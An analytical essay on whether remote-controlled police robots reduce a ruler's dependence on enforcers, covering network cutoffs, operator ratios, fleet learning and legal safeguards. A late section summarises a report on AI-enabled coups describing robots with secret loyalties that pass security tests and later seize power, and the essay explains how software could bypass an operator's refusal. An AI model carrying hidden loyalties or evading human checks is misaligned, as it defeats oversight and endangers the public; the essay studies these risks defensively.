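Rulers who fear their guards are often said to prefer loyal people to able ones. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) explains why that can be rational. In its model, a dictator relies on an adviser to learn whether the regime is in danger, and the adviser can help the opposition by hiding what he knows.

Suppose the regime is in danger 20 percent of the time. If an adviser who is right 95 percent of the time sees warning signs, there is an 83 percent chance that the danger is real. He can hide the warning and be fairly confident that the dictator will fall. For an adviser who is right only 60 percent of the time, the chance is 27 percent. If he hid the warning, the dictator would probably survive and find out that he had hidden it, so the less accurate adviser stays loyal.

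Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes this problem worse over time. A dictator who has repressed his opponents is more likely to die if he loses power, so he chooses even safer and less competent advisers, who let him make terrible decisions. As evidence of favouritism, they note that Vladimir Putin has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

McMahon and Slantchev think rulers don't have to choose between loyalty and competence. In their model, a ruler should appoint the most competent general he can find, since an incompetent one would waste resources, and keep him loyal by limiting the resources he gets. They examined what happened to 27 of Saddam Hussein's senior commanders after the Iran-Iraq War, when he needed their skill less. Nineteen kept their posts or won promotion, two died, two retired, and the researchers couldn't trace the other four.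 This fits their argument but covers only one regime, and Egorov and Sonin list several studies from other settings that do find a trade-off between loyalty and competence.

For a remote force, both solutions require the ruler to have more operators, so he loses some of the advantage of a small cadre. If his most loyal people can run only 20 robots each instead of 40, he needs 1,000 of them instead of 500, and has to recruit people he trusts less. If he hires the most capable people but limits each to 20 robots to reduce the harm any one of them can do, he also needs 1,000.

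The ruler has even less choice about who maintains the software, because a mediocre administrator can break all the robots at once, not just leave some idle as a mediocre operator does.

### What technicians can stop

Mechanics could put pressure on the ruler by striking, but only slowly. Suppose he has 4,000 robots working and 1,000 spares ready to use, 5 percent of the working robots break down each day, and all the mechanics go on strike. The spares would fill the gaps for five days, and two weeks after that about half the posts would be empty. The ruler would have nearly three weeks to find other mechanics or threaten the strikers, though he would have less time if protesters were also smashing robots.

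Software administrators could do the same damage within minutes, because they can send a change to every robot. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later, by which time it had crashed about 8.5 million computers. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, in person. An administrator who did this to 6,000 robots on purpose would stop the whole force, and the ruler would need his mechanics' help to restart it.

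A ruler would also depend on whoever administers the software that assigns robots to operators. That administrator could reassign an operator's 40 robots to someone else, or set them to treat the people in the presidential palace as a prohibited crowd.

The people who can disable a ruler's robots may not work for the ruler. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. According to CNN, someone locked the machines remotely, and they would not start when they reached Chechnya. A government that buys police robots abroad depends on the manufacturer, which might also be able to lock them remotely, or might stop sending updates and spare parts.

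A ruler could still easily arrest an administrator who refused to cooperate. In July 2008 Terry Childs, who ran San Francisco's main data network, refused to give his superiors the passwords. The network kept working, but nobody else could change its settings. Childs gave the passwords to the mayor after about a week in jail. A dictator could probably get them sooner through torture. But passwords wouldn't help much if an administrator had already wiped the robots' software.

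The ruler could reduce the danger by requiring two administrators to approve every important change. If he has ten, and each has a 5 percent chance of turning against him during a revolt, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will but only a 9 percent chance that at least two will, and those two would still have to find each other. But two administrators would also have to approve emergency repairs, so one who stayed at home could delay them.

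### Who can cut the control link

The most powerful outsider is the owner of the network that connects the robots to their operators. The war in Ukraine has provided several examples, all involving Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

The first well-documented Starlink failure across Ukraine's whole front seems to have been an accident. On 24 July 2025 the service went down around the world for about two and a half hours, which SpaceX blamed on a failure in its internal software. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down along the entire front. Nobody had refused an order, but every unit that relied on Starlink lost it at the same moment, a kind of failure that can't happen to a police force on foot.

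In early 2026 SpaceX deliberately cut off Russian troops, who had obtained Starlink terminals and were mounting some of them on attack drones. DroneXL (2026) reported that at the end of January SpaceX made terminals disconnect above roughly 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, just below the cruising speed of those drones. Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser* describes the rule as a restriction on the use of Starlink on vehicles in Ukraine, with no exception for Ukraine's own vehicles.

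A more precise block followed in February, when Ukraine drew up a list of registered terminals and SpaceX disconnected the rest. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said Russian command had collapsed and assaults had stopped in many areas. He had an interest in saying so, but Russian military bloggers also complained of communication problems. In mid-February Ukrainian troops retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, by AFP's count. The Institute for the Study of War, whose maps AFP used, thought the counter-attacks were probably taking advantage of the block.

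A mobile operator could use the same method against police robots. Every robot needs an identity to connect, so the company could disconnect all 4,000 and leave everybody else's phones working. A ruler who bought his connections through middlemen, as Russia's army did with its terminals, would have no contract with the company to enforce.

### The restriction of 14 October 2026

Ukraine had benefited from the February block but later lost part of its own service. Its forces use Starshield, the military version of Starlink, to control fast drones. On 14 October 2026, terminals on fast-moving machines began to lose their connection. Drones stopped in flight and fell, according to Ukrainian reports described in CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*.

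Beskrestnov said that Ukraine had received no warning and that several missions had failed. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) explains that a limit of about 160 kilometres an hour ruled out jet-powered drones. The limit also hampered the interceptors that Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones. It would not have affected a police robot moving at walking pace, but the robot's owner would have learned that somebody else could impose a limit.

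The people involved disagree about who imposed the restriction. Meduza (2026) collected the first public statements. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decide any limits. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, called the restriction "their decision" and a big mistake, though he hoped it might be a technical problem. An unnamed White House official denied that the administration was involved. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). By then Zelenskyy was saying that the disruption reflected political will.

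Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). They said Pentagon leaders received a message that the service needed to be slowed. A senior US official replied that President Donald Trump had never made such a request. The White House didn't answer when Reuters asked whether someone else there had. At the time, Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

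Other sources told the Wall Street Journal that Musk had ordered the restrictions. They disagreed about whether he had discussed the decision with Trump beforehand or only afterwards, according to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026). CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also attributes the decision to Musk. The Telegraph's sources said that he had proposed the limit to Trump, and one said that Trump had agreed, according to the advocacy site YAC News' *Musk ordered Starlink speed cap that sabotaged Ukrainian air defence drones* (2026).

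Some of these accounts are compatible, since Musk could have suggested the limit and someone in the White House could have passed it on. But if anyone gave the order, the limit was not a malfunction, and if that person was Musk, his public statement was at best misleading.

Trump said on 23 October that Musk had lifted the limits, and Zelenskyy confirmed the next day that normal speeds were back. According to h.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону відмовився розслідувати перебої Starlink і Starshield в Україні* (2026), Ukrainian officials rejected Musk's claim that Ukraine had broken the terms of use. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out who was responsible, but he declined. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that his office called it a contractual matter. Two senators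 then gave Musk until 30 November to confirm that SpaceX had kept its records, according to YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026).

The uncertainty was itself a problem for Ukraine, whose officials spent 14 and 15 October calling the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to find out what had happened. A ruler whose remote enforcers stopped working might likewise not know whom to bargain with, whereas a ruler whose riot police stayed in their barracks would at least know which general to approach.

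### Shutting down the internet without stopping the robots

A ruler who shuts down the internet during protests, as Iran's government did across almost the whole country in January 2026, can cut off his own robots if they use the public network. The robots then stop or do only what they can without an operator. If he leaves the network on, protesters can tell one another where the robots are and film what the robots do.

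A rich state can avoid this dependence by building a private network. Covering the 100-square-kilometre city in the earlier bandwidth estimate would take 1,500 base stations. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost $150 million, half the price of 6,000 robots at $50,000 each. A government that can afford the robots can therefore probably afford the network too, at least in its main cities.

But a government that pays for a private network doesn't necessarily control it. Starshield is a service for governments, and the Pentagon is its biggest customer, yet American senators couldn't establish who had limited it. Britain's police use a dedicated radio network, Airwave, that belongs to the American company Motorola Solutions. The government has had to postpone replacing Airwave by about a decade. In 2023 Britain's competition regulator capped Motorola's charges because the emergency services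 had no alternative.

A dictator could own every mast and still need engineers to run the network and a supplier for equipment and updates. China can make most of this itself. A smaller country would probably have to buy it from China, the United States or Europe, and the supplier's government could then influence how the robots were used. Only a few states could launch enough satellites to replace Starlink in places without masts.

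### Has dependence shrunk or moved?

The ruler in the city example depends on far fewer people than before, but some of those who remain can do much more harm alone. The table gives rough estimates of how many people would have to refuse before half his force stopped working.

| Who refuses | People needed | Time until half the force stops |
|---|---|---|
| Police on foot | 10,000 of 20,000 | At once |
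| Operators, in a riot that needs one for each robot | 250 of 500 | At once |
| Mechanics | Nearly all 600 | About three weeks |
| Software administrators | 1 or 2 of 10 | Minutes |
| Owner of the only network | 1 | Seconds |

The ruler can reduce the risk in every row except perhaps the last. He can keep reserve operators, hire extra mechanics, make administrators check one another and give the robots a second control link from a different company. Each measure adds people or companies he has to trust, but the total would still be much smaller than 20,000. With money and a few years to prepare, he could probably make himself safer from a refusal than he was with a mass force, but if he bought robots in a hurry, with foreign software and only one network, he could be in more danger than before.

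The change could matter more to the public than to the ruler. When thousands of police officers refuse to fire, they often do so partly because they or their families share the crowd's complaints, so a mass force gives ordinary people some indirect influence. An administrator may share those complaints too, but ten administrators are much less likely than 20,000 police officers to include people from every district and background. The owner of a foreign network may have no connection with the crowd. He could stop the robots to save the protesters' lives, but he could also stop or restart them to win a contract or to please his own government.

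## Does remote control lead to full autonomy?

Remote control probably leads towards full autonomy, because every hour an operator spends driving a robot can help train software to drive it. Software is likely to take over patrolling and watching long before it can arrest anyone who resists. But operators could stop acting as a check on a ruler even before software replaces them, once each has only seconds to answer requests from dozens of robots.

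### How operators train their replacements

Engineers can train software to imitate a robot's operator, using recordings of what the robot's cameras saw and what the operator did at each moment. But the software's small mistakes add up. Suppose it steers a patrol robot slightly too close to a canal. The operators never drove that close, so the recordings contain no example of how to get away from the edge, and the software may make things worse. A common remedy is to let the software drive, have a person take over when it gets into trouble, and add the rescue to the training data.

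Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, applied this to fleets in which many robots share a few remote supervisors. Software scores each robot by how urgently it needs help and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. The supervisors' actions become training data for the software that all the robots share, so rescuing one robot at a canal can improve how the others perform.

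The researchers measured success by the return on human effort (ROHE):

ROHE = (M / N) × R / (1 + H)

M is the number of supervisors, N the number of robots, R the total reward for the robots' work, and H the time people spend helping. Suppose 10 supervisors look after 100 robots, which complete 5,000 patrols with 499 hours of help. If each patrol counts as 1, ROHE is (10 / 100) × 5,000 / (1 + 499) = 1. If better software lets the robots do the same work with 249 hours of help, ROHE rises to 2.

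In simulations, 100 robots had to walk or turn a cube in one hand, with nobody trying to stop them. The researchers' best method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. They also tried it on four real robot arms that pushed blocks, with two people helping over the internet.

That method begins by leaving stuck robots idle so that supervisors can spend their time teaching the others. A ruler who copied it would have a worse police force at first in return for a more autonomous one later.

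If each robot needs 15 minutes of help an hour, one operator can look after at most four. If a round of training halves that time, the limit rises to eight, and two more such rounds would raise it to 32. Progress might slow once only rare problems remain, but a large fleet meets rare problems often. A problem that occurs once in 10,000 hours of patrol would occur about ten times a day in a fleet of 4,000 robots working around the clock. But a fleet could patrol for years without seeing an uprising.

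### Fleets that learn with less help

Most systems that learned from human takeovers still needed one operator per robot, because somebody had to watch for mistakes. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes software that watches instead. It compares a robot's actions with recordings of people doing the same task, and calls an operator when the two differ too much. On four tasks, including folding a towel and hanging up a mug, the software was right nearly 95 percent of the time. After several rounds of training, the robots needed less than half as much human intervention as with earlier methods.

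Even if the software is 95 percent accurate, most of its alarms in police work could be false. Suppose robots have 1,000 encounters in a day and 20 go wrong. If the software misses 5 percent of the failures and raises an alarm in 5 percent of the normal encounters, it will catch 19 failures and raise 49 false alarms. With nearly three quarters of the alarms false, an operator may stop taking them seriously. The software also checks only whether a robot's behavior matches the recordings, so if they show operators gassing peaceful crowds, it will raise no alarm when a robot does the same.

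*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment that went further. After the initial training, people stopped supplying corrections, and 96 robots learned from one another's successes. When a robot failed, software took up to three seconds of the robot's experience from just before the failure, searched successful runs for similar moments, and trained more heavily on what the successful robots had done then. The success rate at packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. The fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average, or about one per robot every 35 hours, but faults took up only 1.3 percent of the robots' time.

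People still had to tell the software whether each attempt had succeeded and reset the scene for the next. It is easy to see whether a phone is in its box, but harder to judge whether robots have handled a protest well. If a ruler counted an empty square as a success, his robots would learn to repeat whatever had emptied it, including shooting people. He also couldn't reset a crowd and try again, so he would need simulations or data from many real protests.

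Software can even replace the human teacher. *ESI* (2026) describes an AI system that gives a robot decisions and corrections as it works. *OopsieRecover* (2026) describes a method meant to infer a general rule, such as not tilting a full mug, from a few human corrections.

Human corrections are often not very good. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and tended to step in when a robot stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. *ROVE* (2026) also treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality. Training robots on poor corrections would slow the move to autonomy, but poor corrections are also a reason to rely less on operators.

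### Ukraine's combat footage

The largest known effort to turn remote warfare into training data is in Ukraine. The defence ministry's Avengers Labs holds 5 million labelled images of tanks, infantry, drones and other targets. The images came from tens of thousands of flights, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). Software trained on these images analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 percent of enemy targets as they appear, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

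The ministry describes two common uses for this software. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself for the last stretch. In the other, the operator sends a machine to an area, where it finds a target and acts by itself, so the operator no longer chooses whom to attack.

The first use helps against jamming, which is often worst near the target. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that when Britain gained access to the data in 2026, its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it, especially in machines that keep working when communications fail. A ruler would have another reason to want such machines, because the owner of the control link can stop a remote force in seconds but has much less power over robots that carry on without it.

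Other armies are collecting data too. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that Russia's defence ministry has built a similar service. Zavadska's *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (2026) describes a dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users that has gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage.

Labelled images mostly teach software to recognise things, which is only part of an enforcer's job. Someone in a Russian uniform near the front is usually a target, but in a city the software would have to tell a man throwing a petrol bomb from a man running away from one. A government could collect its own footage of protests to train the software. Britain has already used Ukrainian data in a system intended partly for protesters. The government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*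 (2026) says the first trial will protect a defence site from "protestors" and people gathering intelligence. The system uses buried fibre-optic cables as a sensor, so it can detect intruders but can't act against them.

### One operator and four vehicles at Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026 DARPA tested how far robots could carry out an attack before a person had to decide anything. The operator received a satellite image of a simulated threat and sent four vehicles to investigate. Campbell and Slayton (2026) describe in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* how one vehicle climbed a hill while the others waited. Halfway up, it spotted a possible target and stopped. Two more moved up in support, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away.

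The robots drove and searched by themselves, but a human "has to approve any type of engagement", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. DARPA's Jason Gregory said the robots would not fire until a person ordered it. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports in *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026) that his team had spent about five years on the driving software and planned another test in December to get soldiers' opinions.

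In this arrangement the operator makes the last decision, but software has made most of the earlier ones, such as where to stop and what to report as a target. The operator judges the result from a distance. That may be good enough on a firing range with simulated enemies, but in a city, an operator who saw only the moment when a man raised a stick wouldn't know what had happened to the man a minute before.

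### When the operator's veto disappears

An operator's power to refuse depends on how many robots he has and on what they do if he doesn't answer.

| Arrangement | What the operator decides | If he does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1, teleoperation | Every movement and every shot | The robot stands still |
| 1:4, robots steer themselves | Where they go and whether they fire | They patrol but don't fire |
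| 1:40, robots need permission | The requests they send him | They don't fire |
| 1:40, robots need no permission | Which announced shots to block | They fire |
| Full autonomy | Nothing during the mission | There is no operator |

When each robot has its own operator, the operator can refuse a single act. If a supervisor tells him to drive into a woman lying on the ground, he can let go of the controls. The ruler can give the robot to someone else, but that takes a moment, and other people may notice.

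An operator who supervises 40 robots can refuse only what he knows about. Hoque and colleagues distinguish between systems in which a person watches the robots and decides when to take over, and those in which the robot decides when to call for help. They consider the first kind impractical for large fleets, because people get tired and can't concentrate on many robots at once. But in the second kind, the operator learns about the woman on the ground only if the robot's software treats her as a reason to call.

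The operator also has little time to judge each request. If 40 robots each send one every ten minutes, he gets 240 an hour and has 15 seconds for each. He can still refuse a request, but that is hardly enough time to find out whether he should.

Software can also work around a refusal by passing the order to another operator. Suppose one operator in ten would refuse an order to fire. If their decisions are unrelated, two operators will both refuse only 1 percent of the time, and three will all refuse only 0.1 percent of the time. The first operator may never learn that the robot fired anyway. This would be very effective when only a few operators object, but it won't work if an order shocks nearly everyone.

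Refusals might not influence the software that eventually replaces the operators. Hoque and colleagues assume, to simplify the mathematics, that all supervisors would make the same choices. Police operators would choose differently from one another, and a ruler could leave recordings of the reluctant ones out of the training data, so that the software learned only from those who fired.

During a riot, the human check probably disappears once each operator supervises about 40 robots, even though the robots are not yet fully autonomous and the operators are still at their desks. On a quiet night, the same operator might get two requests an hour and think carefully about both. A ruler could preserve the check by making every robot wait as long as the operator needs, but he would have little reason to, because the robots would then be slowest during a riot, when he needed them most.

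### A coup that needs no supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Fully autonomous AI systems that outperform the best human experts could do all these jobs, and a leader could have them made loyal to him alone. He could then seize power without winning anyone over, and afterwards replace even the allies who had helped him.

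They don't think AI systems would be this loyal by default, and they expect pressure to make the systems obey the law. But they describe a scenario in which an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival country. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and their makers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which takes priority. Some of the robots then carry out illegal orders. Controlling a fraction of the army might be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

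The argument depends on AI far more capable than existing systems, as the report acknowledges. In April 2025 it said that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. The argument also requires cheap robots. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $18, keeping one robot at a post around the clock would cost about $158,000 a year. Staffing the same post takes five enforcers, who would cost $50,000 at the $10,000 salary used earlier. The robot becomes cheaper below about $5.70 an hour, if it can do the job equally well.

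A ruler could have a remotely operated force sooner than a fully autonomous one, because the software can be much less capable if people still make the difficult decisions. But he would have to keep hundreds of operators, and some of them might refuse orders, talk to journalists or wait to see who wins.

With full autonomy, a ruler would have no operators to worry about, but he would have to trust whoever built the software. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems could have secret loyalties. For example, a company's chief executive could have military robots built that pass every security test and later carry out a coup for the executive. A ruler can bribe or threaten operators and use informers to learn what they say, but he may have no way to find out what his robots will do when he most needs them.

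Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, also expects power to move from citizens to the companies that make the machines. He writes that desertion and mutiny are "solved problems when robots predominate". That goes too far while people still operate the robots, but he may be right that getting used to battlefields without soldiers makes the move to full autonomy easier. According to Severini, both sides in Ukraine have already used fully autonomous drones that killed people.

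A ruler could rely on a small cadre to operate robots remotely while its work trains the software to run them autonomously. The operators might realise that each hour of good driving helps to replace them, which would give them a reason to teach the robots badly or to demand more money while they still could. But if robots can learn from one another after an initial period, as the 96 did, the operators' bargaining power may not last long.

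### Why remote control may last

Robots in disorderly places may need human operators for a long time. In 2026 the US Army held a contest for humanoid robots, with tasks that included guarding a checkpoint. It chose five winners from 103 proposals. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Robert Griffin, a researcher at one of the winning organisations, said each requirement went beyond what robots could do. His example was a robot that could run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and keep going for 24 hours. A robot at a police checkpoint wouldn't have to do that, so his objection applies more to robot infantry than to robot guards.

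The difficulty of hands-on work is a better reason to expect full autonomy to take longer. *BEE* (2026) calls human corrections "indispensable" for training robots on precise tasks, where an error of a few millimetres can undo all the earlier steps. Even the 98.3 percent success rate for packaging phones would mean 17 failures in 1,000 arrests. Arrests are also harder than packaging because people can resist, and a failed arrest may be harder to correct than a dropped phone.

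These difficulties don't protect people from machines that only watch, block or shoot. A government might have autonomous patrols and still need human arrest teams for decades.

Institutions may also want to keep a person in charge. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that an anti-drone turret still needed human authorisation in an August 2026 US Army exercise with drones and robotic vehicles. Commanders have their own reason to prefer this, because if a robot kills the wrong person, an investigation can stop at the operator who approved it, but without an operator it may move up to whoever deployed the robot.

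A dictator might also keep operators to take the blame, though he could blame a malfunction instead. An operator kept for that purpose doesn't need enough time or information to make a good decision, and the ruler would probably prefer one who approves everything. The job of remote operator could then last for decades without giving anyone much chance to refuse.

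## Do rules requiring human control prevent abuse of remote force?

Rules requiring human control would do little to stop a ruler from abusing remote force. They would keep him from replacing all his operators with software, but they don't set how many operators he must have or who may choose them. The UN talks on such rules deal with war, so a treaty might not cover police robots. Limits on armed robots, and on how many of them one operator may run, would address the problem more directly. But most safeguards work only where courts, legislatures or local governments can still defy the ruler.

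### What the UN talks had agreed by the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and other military powers objected. The conference gave an expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

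The expert group had at least agreed on a working definition in September. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same group, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts more weight on what the user knows. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* explains that once someone switches the weapon on, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, so the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)".

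A teleoperated robot falls outside both definitions because a person picks the target and fires. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems Q and A*, an older document, excludes remotely piloted drones for that reason. In the earlier example of a city of one million, 100 operators on duty ran 4,000 robots that needed permission to fire. That arrangement would satisfy a rule requiring a human to decide on every shot, even if all 100 operators were the ruler's relatives.

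The September definition may cover some police robots that need human permission to fire. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. If only a software setting makes a robot wait for permission, the robot can fire without permission and arguably counts as autonomous. It would then fall under the group's requirement for human judgement and control, but the 100 operators already provide both.

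In den Bosch also described an exception for a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, that the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen themselves. A government could argue that an operator who marks a crowd on a screen has chosen such a group, even if software then aims at each person in it.

Governments also disagree about how much control the text demands. Türkiye told the meeting that the text doesn't require constant, direct human control, and that machines may act on their own within limits a person has already authorised, including to protect themselves. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia wants each state to decide what form control takes. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Armenia welcomed a reference to "a responsible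 human chain of command and control". A dictator who gives orders to a handpicked cadre also has a very short human chain of command.

### Rules for war and rules for riots

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) wouldn't apply to most of what a ruler's police do. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars but explicitly excluded riots and similar disturbances. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it for riot control. A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore restrict a government's army abroad but leave the government free to use the same machines in its own capital.

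*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that if armies develop autonomous weapons for use against people, police may adopt them too. The expert group's July draft contained no ban on targeting people, and the ICRC proposed adding one. The proposed ban would cover a robot that fires when it detects a person, but not a robot whose operator fires.

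Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers policing as well as war. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it argues that police may use lethal force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and that a machine can't judge this because it can't read a person's intentions or talk someone down. A machine would also struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones. People frightened by a robot might act strangely, and the robot could mistake this for a threat. The possibility of meeting one might also keep people away from protests.

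The points about fear also apply to teleoperated robots, since a protester on the street can't tell who is controlling them. The argument about judgement mostly doesn't apply, because a ruler can hire operators who will recognise that a protest is peaceful and gas the protesters anyway.

Human Rights Watch asks for "meaningful" control, which is more than a person pressing a button. Operators would have to understand the system and be able to intervene, and the system could work only in limited areas and for limited periods. An operator with 15 seconds for each request would probably not meet this standard, but a hundred well-trained fanatics with plenty of time would.

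### Does remote control make repression cheaper?

Kyle Bogosian, who has served in a field artillery unit, argued against a ban on autonomous weapons in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that banning autonomy alone wouldn't resolve the common worry that governments will go to war more often if they lose machines instead of soldiers, because remotely controlled vehicles would have the same effect.

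He also doubted that robots would make war deadlier overall. Assuming that half of those killed in wars are civilians, he estimated that total casualties would rise only if governments valued the difference between losing soldiers and losing machines at more than a third of a war's total cost.

A ban on autonomous weapons would still let governments wage war remotely with just as little risk to their soldiers. That argument applies only partly to repression at home. Few police die putting down unarmed protests, so replacing them with robots saves a ruler few lives, whether the robots are autonomous or remotely controlled. He has more to gain from cutting his wage bill and reducing the risk that his enforcers will refuse orders. Remote control cuts the wage bill only if each operator runs several robots, and the operators can still refuse, whereas full autonomy leaves nobody on duty who could.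 A ban might therefore be more useful against a dictator at home than against a government that wants to fight abroad without losing many soldiers. How useful depends on how many operators remain and whether they have time to think.

Several safeguards try to protect those conditions directly.

### Two people to approve each shot

American nuclear missile crews work in pairs, so that neither officer can launch alone. Police could apply the same rule to armed robots. If one operator in ten would refuse an order to fire, 10 percent of such orders would fail when one operator controls the robot, and 19 percent (1 − 0.9²) would fail when two must agree.

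Requiring two people to agree before force is used constrains operators much more than their ruler. The president of the United States can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and the two-person rule for launch crews only prevents them from launching without an order. A ruler with remotely operated police robots could also have software send a request to one operator after another until two agreed.

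Involving more people in a decision to use force doesn't guarantee that any of them will consider whether it is right. In Bogosian's account of artillery, an officer or observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and gun crews carry out the request, but nobody considers whether the killing is moral. A second approver for a police robot would be a better check if he saw the same video as the operator, had to decide whether force was justified, and worked for a separate body, such as a court. A ruler could still remove this check by declaring an emergency.

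### Control rooms under separate commands

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. For police robots, this could mean having mayors and provincial governors each run their own control room. A president who wanted to crush protests nationwide would then need many other politicians to cooperate.

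In a similar arrangement, American National Guard troops normally answer to state governors. In June 2025 President Donald Trump took command of thousands of California's Guard troops against the governor's wishes. A federal judge ruled within a week that this was illegal, but an appeals court let Trump keep control while the case continued.

With robots, a president might not have to persuade the local operators to follow him. If the national government ran the software that assigned robots to control rooms, it could transfer control of a city's robots to its own operators in seconds. Separate commands protect much better against abuse if they also have separate networks and passwords.

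### Records that show tampering

Engineers can make records hard to alter without detection. A computer calculates a short digital fingerprint for each entry, using the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone deletes one entry from Tuesday's record, every later fingerprint stops matching. A court that receives the final fingerprint each night can detect the change, even if the police hold all the video.

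A court still needs the video to find out what happened, and the police may refuse to release it. In 2023, after a newspaper publisher asked Chula Vista's police for a month of drone video, a California appeals court ruled that they could not treat all their drone video as exempt from the public records law. California also requires local police to get approval from elected officials for military-style equipment, including robots, and to report each year on how they used it.

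Rules requiring human control constrain commanders who expect to face a court or an election. A ruler can defeat the rules by switching off video recording, classifying the video or appointing the judges. He can also use the video to find operators who only pretend to obey. Encrypting it so that only a court could open it would reduce that risk, but would keep police supervisors from reviewing ordinary mistakes.

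Forethought suggests taking a fingerprint of an AI model right after training and keeping copies in several safe places. Inspectors could do the same with robot software to check that deployed robots still run the version that requires permission to fire.

### A duty to refuse

Some operators would already have a legal reason to refuse. German soldiers must not obey an order if obeying would be a crime. Non-binding UN principles adopted in 1990 call on governments not to punish police who refuse orders to use force that would violate the principles, or who report colleagues for using such force.

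A duty to refuse unlawful orders is harder to carry out from a control room. A policeman in the square will have seen that the crowd was quiet until tear gas was fired, while an operator who has just taken over a robot sees only people running. The operator may not know enough to recognise an unlawful order in time.

Protecting an operator's job when he refuses an order doesn't protect the person in front of the robot, because a supervisor can hand the controls to someone else. A stronger rule would lock the robot's weapon after a refusal until somebody outside the police had reviewed the order. That could leave police unable to stop a real attacker. A government might therefore want an exception for imminent danger to life, but a ruler would invoke it constantly.

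Forethought also recommends giving people secure ways to report abuses and protecting them from retaliation. The United States has offered drone personnel little of either when classified information is involved. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst who gave a journalist classified documents about drone strikes, received a 45-month prison sentence in 2021.

A duty to refuse relies on operators to constrain their commanders, so it fails if the ruler hires only people who won't refuse. He can also promise to pardon them for obeying.

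### Limits on robots per operator

The most direct way to address the risk of a small cadre would be a legal limit on how many robots one person may operate. America's 2016 rules for small drones let a pilot fly only one at a time unless regulators grant an exception, as they do for light shows. That rule is for safety, but a similar one for armed police robots would force a government to rely on more people who could refuse orders.

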